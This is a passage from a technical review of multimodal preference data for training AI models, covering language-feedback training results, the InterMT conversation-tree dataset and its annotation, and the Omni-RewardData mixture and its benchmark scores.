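| TI2T, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| TI2T, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| TI2T, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| TI2T, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
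| T2I, ImageReward | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| T2I, HPS v2 | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| TI2TI, InterleavedBench | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| TV2T, Video-ChatGPT | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| TA2T, AIR-Bench | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

The tests use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The best evidence for the method is its consistency. LLF pairs did better than binary pairs in all 18 comparisons and never made the model worse, whereas binary pairs did so in three.

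The gains are uneven. On MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows several instructions about a picture at once, LLaVA-1.5-13B with PPO and LLF scored higher than the much larger LLaVA-NeXT-110B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On the video, audio and mixed-output tests, many of the changes are tiny. The table gives a single score for each setup, with no range from repeated training runs, and LLaVA-Bench has only 90 questions about 30 pictures, so a gain of 0.02 or 0.04 could easily be noise.

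The choice of algorithm sometimes mattered more than the source of the pairs. On MIA-Bench, PPO with ordinary binary pairs beat DPO with LLF pairs for both LLaVA models. A team that already has binary pairs could therefore try a different algorithm before collecting critiques.

Ji and colleagues also suggest that LLF works better on stronger models, because the 13B version of LLaVA gained more than the 7B version. It did so in three of the four comparisons. But LLF's advantage over binary pairs was larger for the 7B model on LLaVA-Bench and for the 13B model on MIA-Bench. Two models and two tests are too few to establish whether LLF works better on stronger models.

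### The "5.83 times" improvement

Ji and colleagues summarize these results as an average improvement 5.83 times that of the baseline. They don't show the calculation, but they appear to have averaged the ratios of the gain from LLF to the gain from binary pairs.

Such ratios can be very misleading when the baseline gain is close to zero. For TV2T, the gain from DPO rose from 0.02 to 0.28, a ratio of 14. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on LLaVA-Bench, it rose from 7.90 to 9.87, a ratio of 1.25, although that model ended up with one of the largest gains in the table. The scores are also rounded to two decimal places, so the true TV2T ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 28.

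The ratio isn't meaningful in the three cases where binary pairs made a model worse. The other 15 ratios have a mean of 3.7 and a median of 2.0. Without the two largest, the mean falls to 2.1. No obvious way of averaging the published numbers gives 5.83.

In these experiments, LLF typically improved scores about twice as much as binary pairs did. That is a good result, but the final scores differed by much less than a factor of two. With DPO, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9% higher with LLF than with binary pairs on the video test, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 2% higher on LLaVA-Bench.

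### Better information or fresher responses?

LLF adds information from the feedback, but it also replaces responses from a mixture of models with responses from the model being trained. For TI2T, the binary pairs include answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-Vision, whereas both answers in an LLF pair come from LLaVA. Since DPO works best on pairs from the starting model, the new responses could raise the scores even if the feedback contained little useful information. PPO can benefit too, because its reward model learns from the kind of response it will later score.

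Ji and colleagues partly addressed this with an ablation, a test in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method. They compared the second attempts with the first on prompts outside the training data. The trained feedback model wrote the comments in one version, and the untrained original model wrote them in the other. The table shows how often the second attempt won.

| Source of the comments | TI2T | TA2T | TV2T | T2I | TI2TI |
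|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained original model | 44.8% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 33.4% | 41.8% |
| Trained feedback model | 57.8% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 56.9% | 67.2% |

When the models criticised their own answers and tried again without training on the annotators' feedback, the second attempt lost more often than it won in all five tasks (assuming few ties). Training on that feedback made the models' comments useful, so it contained information that the original models lacked or could not put into words.

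However, the judges in this test may have favoured the trained version. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged the media for which they had helped write the feedback, so the feedback model had learnt partly from feedback that its judge helped write.

The win rates can also be used to estimate roughly how noisy the LLF pairs are. The second attempt did not win in 42% of the TI2T cases. If the training pairs are similar and nobody filters them, about two in five have a preferred response that is no better than the rejected one. The human labels are noisy too. Without feedback, annotators agreed on only 62.5% of TI2T pairs.

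The ablation's main limitation is that it measures the quality of the second attempts and involves no DPO or PPO training, so it cannot show how much of the improvement in the main table comes from the feedback and how much from newly generated responses. One way to separate the two, which the paper does not include, would be to have the starting model write two responses to each prompt without feedback, ask judges to choose between them, and train on an equal number of those pairs.

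The TI2TI results come closest to a controlled comparison, because Chameleon-7B wrote the responses in both the binary pairs and the LLF pairs. With DPO, the LLF pairs raised the score by 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the binary pairs. With PPO, the LLF pairs raised it by 0.15, while the binary pairs lowered it by 0.28. This suggests that fresher responses don't fully explain LLF's advantage, but the results cover only one model on one test, and the DPO difference is small.

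Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models on amounts of language feedback equal to 25%, 50% and 75% of the amount of binary feedback, then had each model produce the same number of pairs. Even the smaller amounts led to better results than binary pairs did, and reducing the amount did little harm. They conclude that collecting a small amount of language feedback is a better use of resources than collecting a large number of binary choices.

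This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but a critique takes much longer to write than a choice takes to make, so a quarter as many critiques could easily cost more than the full set of choices. One would also expect this result if fresh responses caused much of the gain, because the number of fresh pairs stayed the same while the number of critiques fell.

### What later experiments found

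Later work has supplied better controls, though mainly for text. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the critique's information from the effect of fresh responses. Llama-3.1-8B attempted a problem, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and tried again. It was then trained to produce the improved answer on its first attempt. A control version replaced the critique with a single sentence marking the previous answer correct or incorrect. Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the responses in both versions, so freshness could not favour either one.

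With this training method, full critiques clearly beat the one-sentence verdict on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. When Song and colleagues instead used ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, critiques made little difference to first attempts on the puzzles. Critiques can therefore contain useful information that a verdict lacks, but how much a model learns from it depends on the training method. These results don't show how much critiques from a less capable critic would help.

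Song and colleagues also trained the small model to predict the critiques, using the same kind of cross-entropy loss as LLF. The model that answers the questions learned this alongside its normal training, whereas LLF trains a separate copy to write feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy on one set of logic puzzles reached 88%, compared with 37% for training on rewards alone. The gain on MATH500, a set of math problems, was much smaller, from 52.6% to 56.7%. Ji and colleagues did not try this, but their data would allow it for any model that can write text about the relevant medium.

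Another missing comparison is between rewriting with feedback and rewriting without it. Wang and colleagues trained two editing models on the same human edits of text responses, one with the critiques and one without. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts, the model with critiques scored 86.4 and the model without them scored 84.5, while the unedited responses scored 85.0. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. The margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points each way, so the evidence that critiques help on difficult prompts is only suggestive.

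If the same pattern holds in other media, a builder should collect written critiques for demanding requests, such as a video with several events in a fixed order. A choice between two images may be enough for a request for a simple picture of a fox.

*HelpSteer3* also suggests that the need for a trained critic was not limited to the small models of 2024. When a 70-billion-parameter model criticised and edited its own responses, its Arena Hard score stayed about the same, at 84.6. The responses grew from an average of about 2,200 characters to nearly 3,600 because the model's critiques repeatedly called for more detail. Tayal and colleagues, drawing on a wider set of studies, similarly conclude that dedicated critics consistently do better than models that criticise themselves. They add that it is still unclear when language feedback makes training more efficient or improves its results.

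Feedback can also take a form between a written critique and a bare choice. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn the human critiques from HelpSteer3 into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as "clarity: yes" or "accuracy of information: no". The model had to quote the passage that supported each judgement. They then kept only the principles that matched the other annotators' feedback, which cut the number from about 1.2 million to roughly 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

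Reward models trained on these judgements could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on similar data. They can also score a response on whichever principle the user names, which a model trained only on overall choices cannot do. The heron critique would convert easily into "correct order of events: yes" and "realistic movement: no". The conversion would lose the detail that the neck stretched, so a developer who wants to fix that fault in the generator would still need the original sentence.

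## InterMT: conversations that mix text and images

Every record in Align-Anything-200K ends after one response, but people often continue the conversation. For example, someone might ask for a drawing of a vase and realise only after seeing it that the vase should be further to the left. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that preferences change during a conversation, so a dataset should record judgements of whole conversations as well as single answers. Most of the team work at Peking University, and Ji is one of the lead authors.

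Chen and colleagues wanted people to compare long conversations in which both sides used text and images. The models of early 2025 could not produce such conversations well. Many could interpret images but not generate them, and those that did both did not reliably keep content and style consistent. Align-Anything's TI2TI subset used a modified Chameleon-7B for single responses. For longer exchanges, Chen and colleagues combined several models with image tools, then had people judge the results.

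### Choosing the opening questions

InterMT started from 100,000 image–text examples. Of these, 72.1% came from public datasets, 22.8% from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and 5.1% from human writers. The public datasets include Align-Anything-200K, so InterMT is not a fully independent test for a model trained on that dataset.

GPT-4o assessed whether each example was likely to lead to a conversation, and helped to filter and rewrite them. Chen and colleagues looked for five situations:

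- The user cannot yet say clearly what they need.
- The first answer is likely to disappoint.
- The task takes several steps.
- The user is exploring a subject or wants company.
- The text and the pictures have to be reconciled.

This left 15,604 seed questions, each of which opens a conversation. They cover more than 15 kinds of task, including hairstyle design, visual stories and data visualisation.

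### Growing a conversation into a tree

An agent here is a model that can use tools. Some agents play the user and others play the assistant. Suppose the seed question is a photo of an orchid with roots growing out of its pot and the text "Does this need a new pot?" The assistant writes an answer and leaves a captioned placeholder wherever a picture would help. GPT-4o reads each placeholder and chooses a tool. An image editor could circle the dead roots in the user's photo, a web search could find a picture of healthy roots, and a generator such as FLUX.1-schnell could draw the orchid in its new pot.

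The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. With this many models generating text, recognising one model's style helps a reward model less than it does on Align-Anything's video and audio questions.

After each answer, the agents propose 10 follow-up questions, and the pipeline typically keeps one to three. A follow-up may ask for more detail, challenge the answer, react emotionally or move to the next step of a task. The agents then write at least 10 candidate answers to each question, with several candidate pictures, and the pipeline typically keeps two to four answers.

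Suppose InterMT keeps two questions and two answers each time. The orchid question gets two answers, and each answer leads to two follow-up questions. Each of these four questions gets two answers, which makes eight different two-turn conversations. A third turn makes 32. By then the agents have written at least 10 + 40 + 160 = 210 candidate answers, and InterMT has kept 42 of them.

If the pipeline keeps M questions after each answer and N answers to each question, a tree contains N × (M × N)ⁿ⁻¹ conversations of n turns. The table shows the number for one seed question.

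| Turns | 1 question, 2 answers | 2 questions, 2 answers | 3 questions, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 576 |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 6,912 |
| 5 | 32 | 512 | 82,944 |

Even the middle column would give about 8 million five-turn conversations across all the seed questions, too many for people to read. Reading them would also be very repetitive, because neighbouring branches share most of their turns.

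The shared turns are also the main advantage of a tree. Two branches may be identical until the assistant's third answer. A judge comparing those answers sees the same history behind both, so the preference is only about the answers.

### Pruning, and a weak point in the image filter

The pipeline first picks the best picture for each placeholder, using a score that weights visual quality at 70% and the match between picture and caption at 30%. Visual quality combines sharpness, colourfulness, resolution, contrast and brightness. The match score comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a text, from −1 to 1.

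As published, the formula gives the match much less influence than 30%. It rescales measures such as sharpness so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. It also converts the CLIP rating to a scale from 0 to 1, but doesn't spread the candidates across that scale, and CLIP ratings tend to fall in a narrow band. If a correct picture rates 0.30 and a wrong one 0.15, the correct picture gains only about 0.02 in the final score, while the sharpest candidate gains 0.175 over the blurriest for sharpness alone. A plain drawing that shows which roots to cut could therefore lose to a sharp, colourful photo of an orchid in flower.

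Later filters probably catch some of these mistakes. The pipeline uses GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to check that each turn fits the earlier ones in content and style, and it removes branches with irrelevant pictures or questions that stray too far. A builder who copies the method could still improve it with little extra work by rejecting poor matches before comparing visual quality.

Each seed question produced at least eight conversations before pruning. After pruning, 52,600 conversations remained, an average of 3.4 per question. Each contains 5.33 images on average, and 41.92% have five or more turns.

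### Judging turns and whole conversations

People supplied 32,459 sets of preference annotations on this material. They scored four dimensions for each turn and five for each conversation, almost always from 0 to 3.

| Level | Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Local image–text consistency | The words describe the picture accurately |
| Turn | Visual perceptual quality | The picture looks natural, without distortions |
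| Turn | Contextual coherence | The answer follows from what came before |
| Turn | Text quality | The writing is clear, correct and free of repetition |
| Conversation | Context awareness | The assistant remembers earlier requests and rejections |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | The user ends up with everything they asked for |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | The necessary steps all appear, in a workable order |
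| Conversation | Global image–text consistency | Pictures match the text throughout and appear when needed |
| Conversation | Style coherence | Subjects, colours and rendering stay consistent between pictures |

The two levels can give different results. An assistant might write five excellent answers about pots, bark and watering without telling the user to cut off the dead roots. Each turn would deserve a high score, but the conversation would lose points for omitting that crucial step. Chen and colleagues report this pattern in their data, where individually plausible answers can add up to a conversation that drifts from the user's aim.

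Two scoring rules can produce scores that don't reflect how well the assistant generates images. If only one turn contains a picture, style coherence gets the full 3 points by default. If a turn has no generated picture, annotators rate the visual quality of the user's own image instead, so a text-only answer to a sharp orchid photo could earn 3 points for visual quality. Anyone training an image generator on these scores should remove such cases first.

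The annotation company AIJet Data managed the work, using 30 full-time annotators experienced in multimodal labelling. They worked on a web platform adapted from earlier Peking University projects. They scored each turn and chose the better of two, then did the same for complete conversations. A withdrawal button let them reject unsuitable items, such as questions with missing context. The guidelines also treat items as impossible to grade if they are highly subjective, such as creative writing, or beyond the annotator's knowledge, such as advanced coding or finance. Creative writing is one of the dataset's task categories, so that category may contain fewer difficult comparisons than readers would expect.

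Chen and colleagues call their checking process dual verification. A professional quality-control team reviewed the annotations and returned those with low consistency for relabelling, and the researchers then audited a sample. According to the appendix, this audit covered 20% of the data, while a figure caption in the NeurIPS conference version refers to checks on 5–10%.

Annotators also wrote language feedback and a reason for each score. Chen and colleagues state that this feedback raised agreement between annotators by 5–10 percentage points, but their table shows smaller gains on the three dimensions it covers: 4.6 points on crucial steps, 4.4 on local image–text consistency and 1.7 on visual quality. As with Align-Anything, higher agreement does not prove that the judgements improved.

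### How far models agreed with people

Chen and colleagues tested six models as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. The models agreed with people on about 60% of scores for single turns and on noticeably fewer for whole conversations. The researchers conclude that models should not replace human annotators until there is firm evidence that their feedback works.

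The detailed results support that caution, but they do not show that length was the main difficulty. The table shows how well people agreed with each other without written feedback, and how well the six models agreed with people on average when the models gave scores without reasons. The two columns may use different samples, so comparing figures within a column is safer.

| Dimension | People with people | Models with people |
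|---|---|---|
| Local image–text consistency | 83% | 41% |
| Visual perceptual quality | 84% | 61% |
| Contextual coherence | 86% | 77% |
| Text quality | 86% | 75% |
| Context awareness | 82% | 68% |
| Helpfulness and completeness | 81% | 57% |
| Crucial step recognition | 84% | 60% |
| Global image–text consistency | 81% | 11% |
| Style coherence | 83% | 67% |

The models' average agreement with people is 64% for turns and 53% for conversations. Excluding global image–text consistency raises the conversation average to 63%, which nearly closes the gap. Agreement on that dimension is only 11%, while picking one of the four scores at random would give about 25%. This suggests that the models applied the dimension differently from the annotators, perhaps by using a different standard for when a picture was necessary. Image–text consistency also has the lowest figure for single turns, so comparing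 words with pictures seems to have been a bigger problem than following a long conversation.

On other dimensions, agreement can make the models look better than they were. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both matched people on exactly 68.1% of style-coherence scores, whether or not they gave reasons. Most likely, they gave nearly every conversation the same score, which people chose 68.1% of the time. Their scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.05 to 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Chen and colleagues also suspect the models were partly guessing. If most human scores were the same, that would raise agreement between people too.

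Choosing the better of two responses is a more relevant test for a preference dataset. The five models with published results did little better than chance, with average accuracy between 50% and 55% for both turns and conversations. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably improve their accuracy. Some models also favoured responses in a particular position, which a builder can detect by swapping the order.

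The models did better at describing a conversation than at judging it. Chen and colleagues asked them to identify the crucial steps in each conversation. GPT-4o then compared their answers with human-written ones and gave scores as high as 4.38 out of 5, and three experts reviewed each score. A model could thus help an annotator find the important turns in a long exchange, even if a person makes the choice.

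All six judges are now at least a year and a half old, and the NeurIPS version reports the same six. These results, including the 60% figure, therefore don't show how well current models would do. The test, InterMT-Bench, is public, so a builder can run a newer judge on it. How accurately the judge chooses between pairs would be more informative than how well it agrees on scores.

### Training a judge on the annotations

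Chen and colleagues also trained their own judges from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They compared two uses of the Bradley–Terry penalty. In the turn-level version, x is the conversation so far and the two responses are alternative next answers. In the conversation-level version, x is only the seed question and the two responses are complete conversations.

The turn-level version predicted human preferences better, probably because each label applies to one answer. A conversation-level label covers several answers, as well as follow-up questions that may differ between the branches. If one simulated user asks better questions, that conversation may win even though its assistant was no better.

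Judges trained on more of the early turns also became better at predicting preferences in later ones, although the benefit faded further into the conversation. PKU-Alignment's *InterMT* collection on Hugging Face includes the dataset, the benchmark images and a judge model that scores individual turns. Chen and colleagues report 75% consistency for this model. No seed question appears in both the training and test sets, but the same agents and tools produced both sets. Some of the 75% could therefore come from recognising patterns in those tools' output.

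### What the toolchain leaves out

In InterMT, one model usually writes a caption and a separate tool supplies the picture. The main drawback of this workaround is that its errors may differ from those of a model that generates images natively, within the same network that writes the text. In InterMT, the user's white orchid may turn pink because the caption did not mention its colour. A native model can use the original photo directly. It may keep the flower white but change the number of buds each time it redraws the plant. Preferences about the pink orchid would contain little information about that fault.

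The retrieved pictures create another mismatch because some answers contain real photographs from Google Images or Pinterest, which lack the distortions that generators introduce. A reward model trained on these answers could learn to give higher scores to signs of a real photograph, and a native generator would then learn to imitate those signs even when a simple diagram would be more useful.

The separation is incomplete, because the image editor was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with native image generation. Judgements about clear writing or forgotten requests should also carry over to a native model better than judgements about pictures. Still, a team training a native model would benefit from collecting some new comparisons of that model's own conversations, especially for style coherence and both kinds of image–text consistency.

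The users are artificial too. The agents are told to act like a "curious and thoughtful human", whereas real people may change the subject, send a blurry photo or give up after one bad answer. Because the annotators judge these exchanges from outside, InterMT records which conversation an observer prefers. It contains much less evidence about how a person's own wishes change after seeing a picture, although that was the reason for studying conversations.

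InterMT has no audio or video. Its prompt templates allow placeholders for both, but the default setting permits only text and images. *A Versatile Multimodal Agent for Multimedia Content Generation* (2026) describes an agent that can generate, edit and retrieve images, video, audio and speech. A builder could connect tools with these abilities to the same kind of tree and add dimensions for sound and movement.

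## Omni-RewardData: joining existing datasets and adding stated criteria

Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built Omni-RewardData by joining preference datasets that other teams had already published, then having models add criteria to some of the pairs. They added no new human labels to the training data. The set is ten times the size of InterMT, which needed 30 full-time annotators to produce about 32,000 sets of judgements. They wanted to train a single reward model that could judge several modalities and also follow criteria stated in words. They described the dataset in a preprint in October 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

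### What went into the mixture

The table divides the pairs into general ones, which carry only a choice, and pairs with a criterion.

| Task | General pairs | Pairs with a criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T | RLAIF-V 83,124; OmniAlign-V-DPO 50,000 | from RLAIF-V 15,867; from VLFeedback 12,311 | 161,302 |
| T2T | Skywork-Reward-Preference 50,000 | from Skywork-Reward-Preference 16,376; from UltraFeedback 7,901 | 74,277 |
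| T2I | HPD v2 50,000; EvalMuse 2,944 | from HPD v2 8,959; from Open-Image-Preferences 8,105 | 70,008 |
| T2V | VideoDPO 10,000; VisionReward 1,795 | none | 11,795 |
| All | 247,863 | 69,519 | 317,382 |

Half of the pairs in Omni-RewardData are written answers about images. Video pairs make up less than 4% and have no stated criteria. The dataset has no audio, although the test set that Jin and colleagues built alongside it has 768 audio items.

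### Adding a criterion to an existing pair

Jin and colleagues made the 69,519 criterion pairs by showing GPT-4o pairs of responses from existing datasets. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that would favour one response and named that response as the winner. Three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, then checked whether the label followed from the criterion. The researchers argue that checking a label is easier than writing a criterion, so the checkers can catch some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

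The checkers' test results give a rough idea of how reliable they are, because the test uses the same kind of question. On text, with ties excluded, the three checkers matched the human label 81% to 87% of the time. On generated images, they matched it only 66% to 71% of the time, and GPT-4o itself matched it 70% of the time.

If an image pair survived only when all three checkers agreed with GPT-4o, and the four models made their mistakes independently, about 4% of the surviving labels would be wrong, down from 30%. The check would also have removed more than three quarters of the pairs. The real error rate could be higher, since models often overlook the same details, and GPT-4o-mini comes from the same developer as GPT-4o. It could also be lower, because GPT-4o could pick an obvious difference to write about. Jin and colleagues do not report how many pairs failed the check or whether all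 three models had to agree.

GPT-4o also had both responses as input when it wrote the criterion. People usually know what they want before they see the results, and often both responses satisfy them or neither does. The criterion pairs always have a winner, so they contain no examples of such ties.

### Two criteria, one pair of images

This invented example shows what a criterion changes. The prompt is "A birthday card with a fox on a bicycle". Image 1 looks like an oil painting, with every hair visible and balloons filling the background. Image 2 is a flat drawing with a small fox in one corner and a wide, empty sky.

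| Criterion | Score of image 1 | Score of image 2 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture should have realistic fur and a detailed background. | 1.5 | 0.3 | Image 1 (77%) |
| The picture should leave room for a handwritten greeting. | 0.2 | 1.6 | Image 2 (80%) |

The predictions come from the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores r(c, x, y) that also depend on the criterion c.

A reward model that never sees the criterion gets the same prompt and images twice, with opposite labels because the two people wanted different cards. The best it can do is give both images the same score, for a penalty of 0.69 on each record. With the criterion, the penalties in this example fall to 0.26 and 0.22.

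Jin and colleagues put the criterion in the system message, an instruction that the model receives before the prompt. A criterion can cover what a fixed rubric leaves out. In one test item, a user asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi, and the criterion is that the response should discourage unethical behaviour, a dimension that Align-Anything's rubric lacks.

### Different meanings of "better"

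The general pairs have no such instruction, and the standards for a good response differ between their sources. RLAIF-V focuses mainly on avoiding hallucination. HPD v2 records which pictures people liked, EvalMuse covers how well a picture matches its prompt, and VideoDPO combines visual quality with the match to the prompt. People labelled HPD v2 and EvalMuse, but RLAIF-V, UltraFeedback and VLFeedback rely on feedback from AI models, so the labels in those three reflect whatever the models tended to overlook or overrate.

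In a joined dataset, the largest source has the most influence on what "better" means. RLAIF-V supplies 62% of the general TI2T pairs, so a reward model trained on them would probably be better at spotting hallucinations than at other things. Jin and colleagues trained such a model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, by fitting MiniCPM-o-2.6 to the full mixture. On VL-RewardBench, an outside test of judgements about image questions, it scored 89.3% on hallucination, the highest of the 19 models listed. On general questions it scored 50.8%, against 84.7% for the best model. (The preprint gave the second figure as 81.5%.) Results were similar on Multimodal RewardBench, another outside test, where the model led on correctness with 71.3% but scored 58.4% on general preference, about ten points behind GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are consistent with the makeup of the training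 data, though the base model may share some of the weaknesses.

One possible remedy, which Jin and colleagues did not test, is to write each source's own standard into the criterion slot, for example "The answer should mention nothing that the picture does not show" for RLAIF-V. The model could then tell the standards apart. Recording each pair's source would also let dataset builders give less weight to a source that turns out to be faulty.

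### A test set labelled by three of its authors

The accompanying test, Omni-RewardBench, has human labels and is separate from the training data. It contains 3,725 items in nine tasks, including image editing (TI2I) and text-to-3D, in which the judge sees a generated object from several angles. Each item has one criterion. For example, one text-to-audio (T2A) prompt asks for a woman speaking, followed by a dog barking and whimpering. One clip wins if the criterion is clear speech, and the other wins if the criterion is how easy the sounds are to tell apart.

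Three of the paper's authors, all doctoral students in computer science, wrote the criteria and labelled the responses. Since 23% of the items were discarded for invalid criteria and another 15% for conflicting preferences, they must have started with about 6,000. Nearly one in five items with a valid criterion were discarded because the three could not agree, even though the criterion told them what to look for. Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

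The researchers argue that explicit criteria make the annotators' similar backgrounds less of a problem. This is convincing for a criterion like keeping a cake in the corner of a photo unchanged, but less so for one like making a dog look cute. The same three annotators also chose which criteria to test, and a card designer or a sound engineer might have chosen quite different ones.

Each pair of responses in the test has several criteria, with averages ranging from 2.0 per pair in image editing to 7.6 in T2I. If each criterion counts as one item, as the paper's definition implies, the 3,725 items cover only about 1,150 different pairs. The 509 T2I items would come from fewer than 70 pairs of images, so a model that misreads one image could get several items wrong. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

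Some sources also appear in both the test and training data. HPD v2 supplies images for the test and pairs for training, and VLFeedback supplies prompts for the test and criterion pairs for training. The items may differ, but it would be sensible to check for duplicates before training on one set and testing on the other.

### How the models of 2024 and 2025 performed

Jin and colleagues tested 30 general-purpose models and several specialised reward models, all from spring 2025 or earlier. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. Ties count in every column except the one marked otherwise.

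| Task | Items | Average | Average, ties excluded | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 417 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| TI2T | 528 | 55.5 | 68.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 60.2 |
| TV2T | 443 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| TA2T | 357 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 62.8 | – | 70.6 |
| T2I | 509 | 55.3 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 58.4 |
| T2V | 529 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
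| T2A | 411 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 44.5 | – | 64.0 |
| Text-to-3D | 302 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| TI2I | 229 | 48.6 | 58.1 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 59.0 |
| Overall | 3,725 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 65.4 |

On the seven tasks that both models attempted, GPT-4o averages 67.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.5%. Jin and colleagues name Claude as the strongest proprietary model, but the overall score averages only the tasks a model can attempt. The two audio tasks therefore lowered GPT-4o's overall score but were left out of Claude's.

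T2A, image editing and text-to-3D have the lowest averages, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training data for these media. But the causes seem to differ. GPT-4o scored about 70% on editing and 3D, well above its 59% on ordinary images, so a capable model could already judge them fairly well. Weaker models lower the averages, sometimes for reasons unrelated to judgement. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 12% on editing when it had only two options, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to return a usable verdict.

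Only six of the general-purpose models could process audio, and all six had difficulty judging generated clips. Their average accuracy was 34.8% with ties allowed and 52.6%, little better than chance, when ties were excluded and they had to pick a winner. The published percentages imply that fewer than 4% of the T2A labels are ties, so the models must often have predicted a tie when one clip was preferred. Omni-RewardModel-BT, which was trained without audio, reached 66.4% on the same forced choice, though this may not hold for clips from generators other than Tango.

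The criteria caused many of the errors. Jin and colleagues first asked models which response they preferred without giving them a criterion, then compared their accuracy on items where the correct label matched that preference and items where it did not. Accuracy on the conflicting items was 26 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one editing example, the instruction was to replace a coffee with a beer, and the criterion was that the beer should be unmistakable. GPT-4o accepted that both edits showed beer, but rejected the one people had chosen because of extra glasses and a changed cupcake, which were reasonable complaints but not part of the criterion.

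The six models tested did 18 to 29 points worse as judges when they scored each response separately instead of comparing the two directly. In a separate experiment, writing a critique before the verdict helped weak models, raising Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 40.9% to 49.6%, but made little difference to strong ones and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 66.4% to 64.1%.

None of these models is current, so the scores are now mainly a baseline. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a newer test for images, has 1,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image and image editing, with responses from 23 more recent models and agents.

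### What the criteria and the mixture each contributed

Jin and colleagues also trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on parts of the data. The table extends the earlier comparison of training selections, again with ties allowed.

| Training pairs | T2T | TI2T | TV2T | TA2T | T2I | T2V | T2A | Text-to-3D | TI2I | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pairs only | 54.9 | 49.8 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.7 |
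| TI2T only | 74.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 69.8 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| T2I and T2V only | 52.3 | 45.8 | 51.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 56.9 | 67.6 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| Everything | 75.3 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Adding the criterion pairs to the general ones raised the overall score by nearly seven points. Almost all of the large gains were on written answers: 20 points on T2T, 15 on TA2T and 10 on TI2T. The full mixture has 28% more pairs, but the extra pairs alone are unlikely to explain the 20-point gain on T2T.

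The criterion pairs made no difference on generated images, even though about 17,000 of them are about images. GPT-4o's labels may have been too noisy there, or the model's vision component, which Jin and colleagues kept fixed during training, may not capture the details that the criteria mention. Many of the T2I criteria may also describe qualities most people want anyway, such as fine detail, so that a general sense of quality is enough. So far, there is no evidence that criteria of this kind make a reward model for images easier to steer.

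Joining the datasets mostly saves the trouble of running two reward models, with almost no loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues conclude that mixed data leads to significantly better generalisation, and the full mixture's overall score is at least six points above that of any single selection. But the version trained on TI2T alone comes within about two points of the full mixture on all four tasks with written answers, and the version trained on images and video matches it on images, video, 3D and editing. Using the first for written answers and the second for everything else would average 64.4%, one point below the full mixture. Generated audio is the only task where the mixture clearly beats both of these models.

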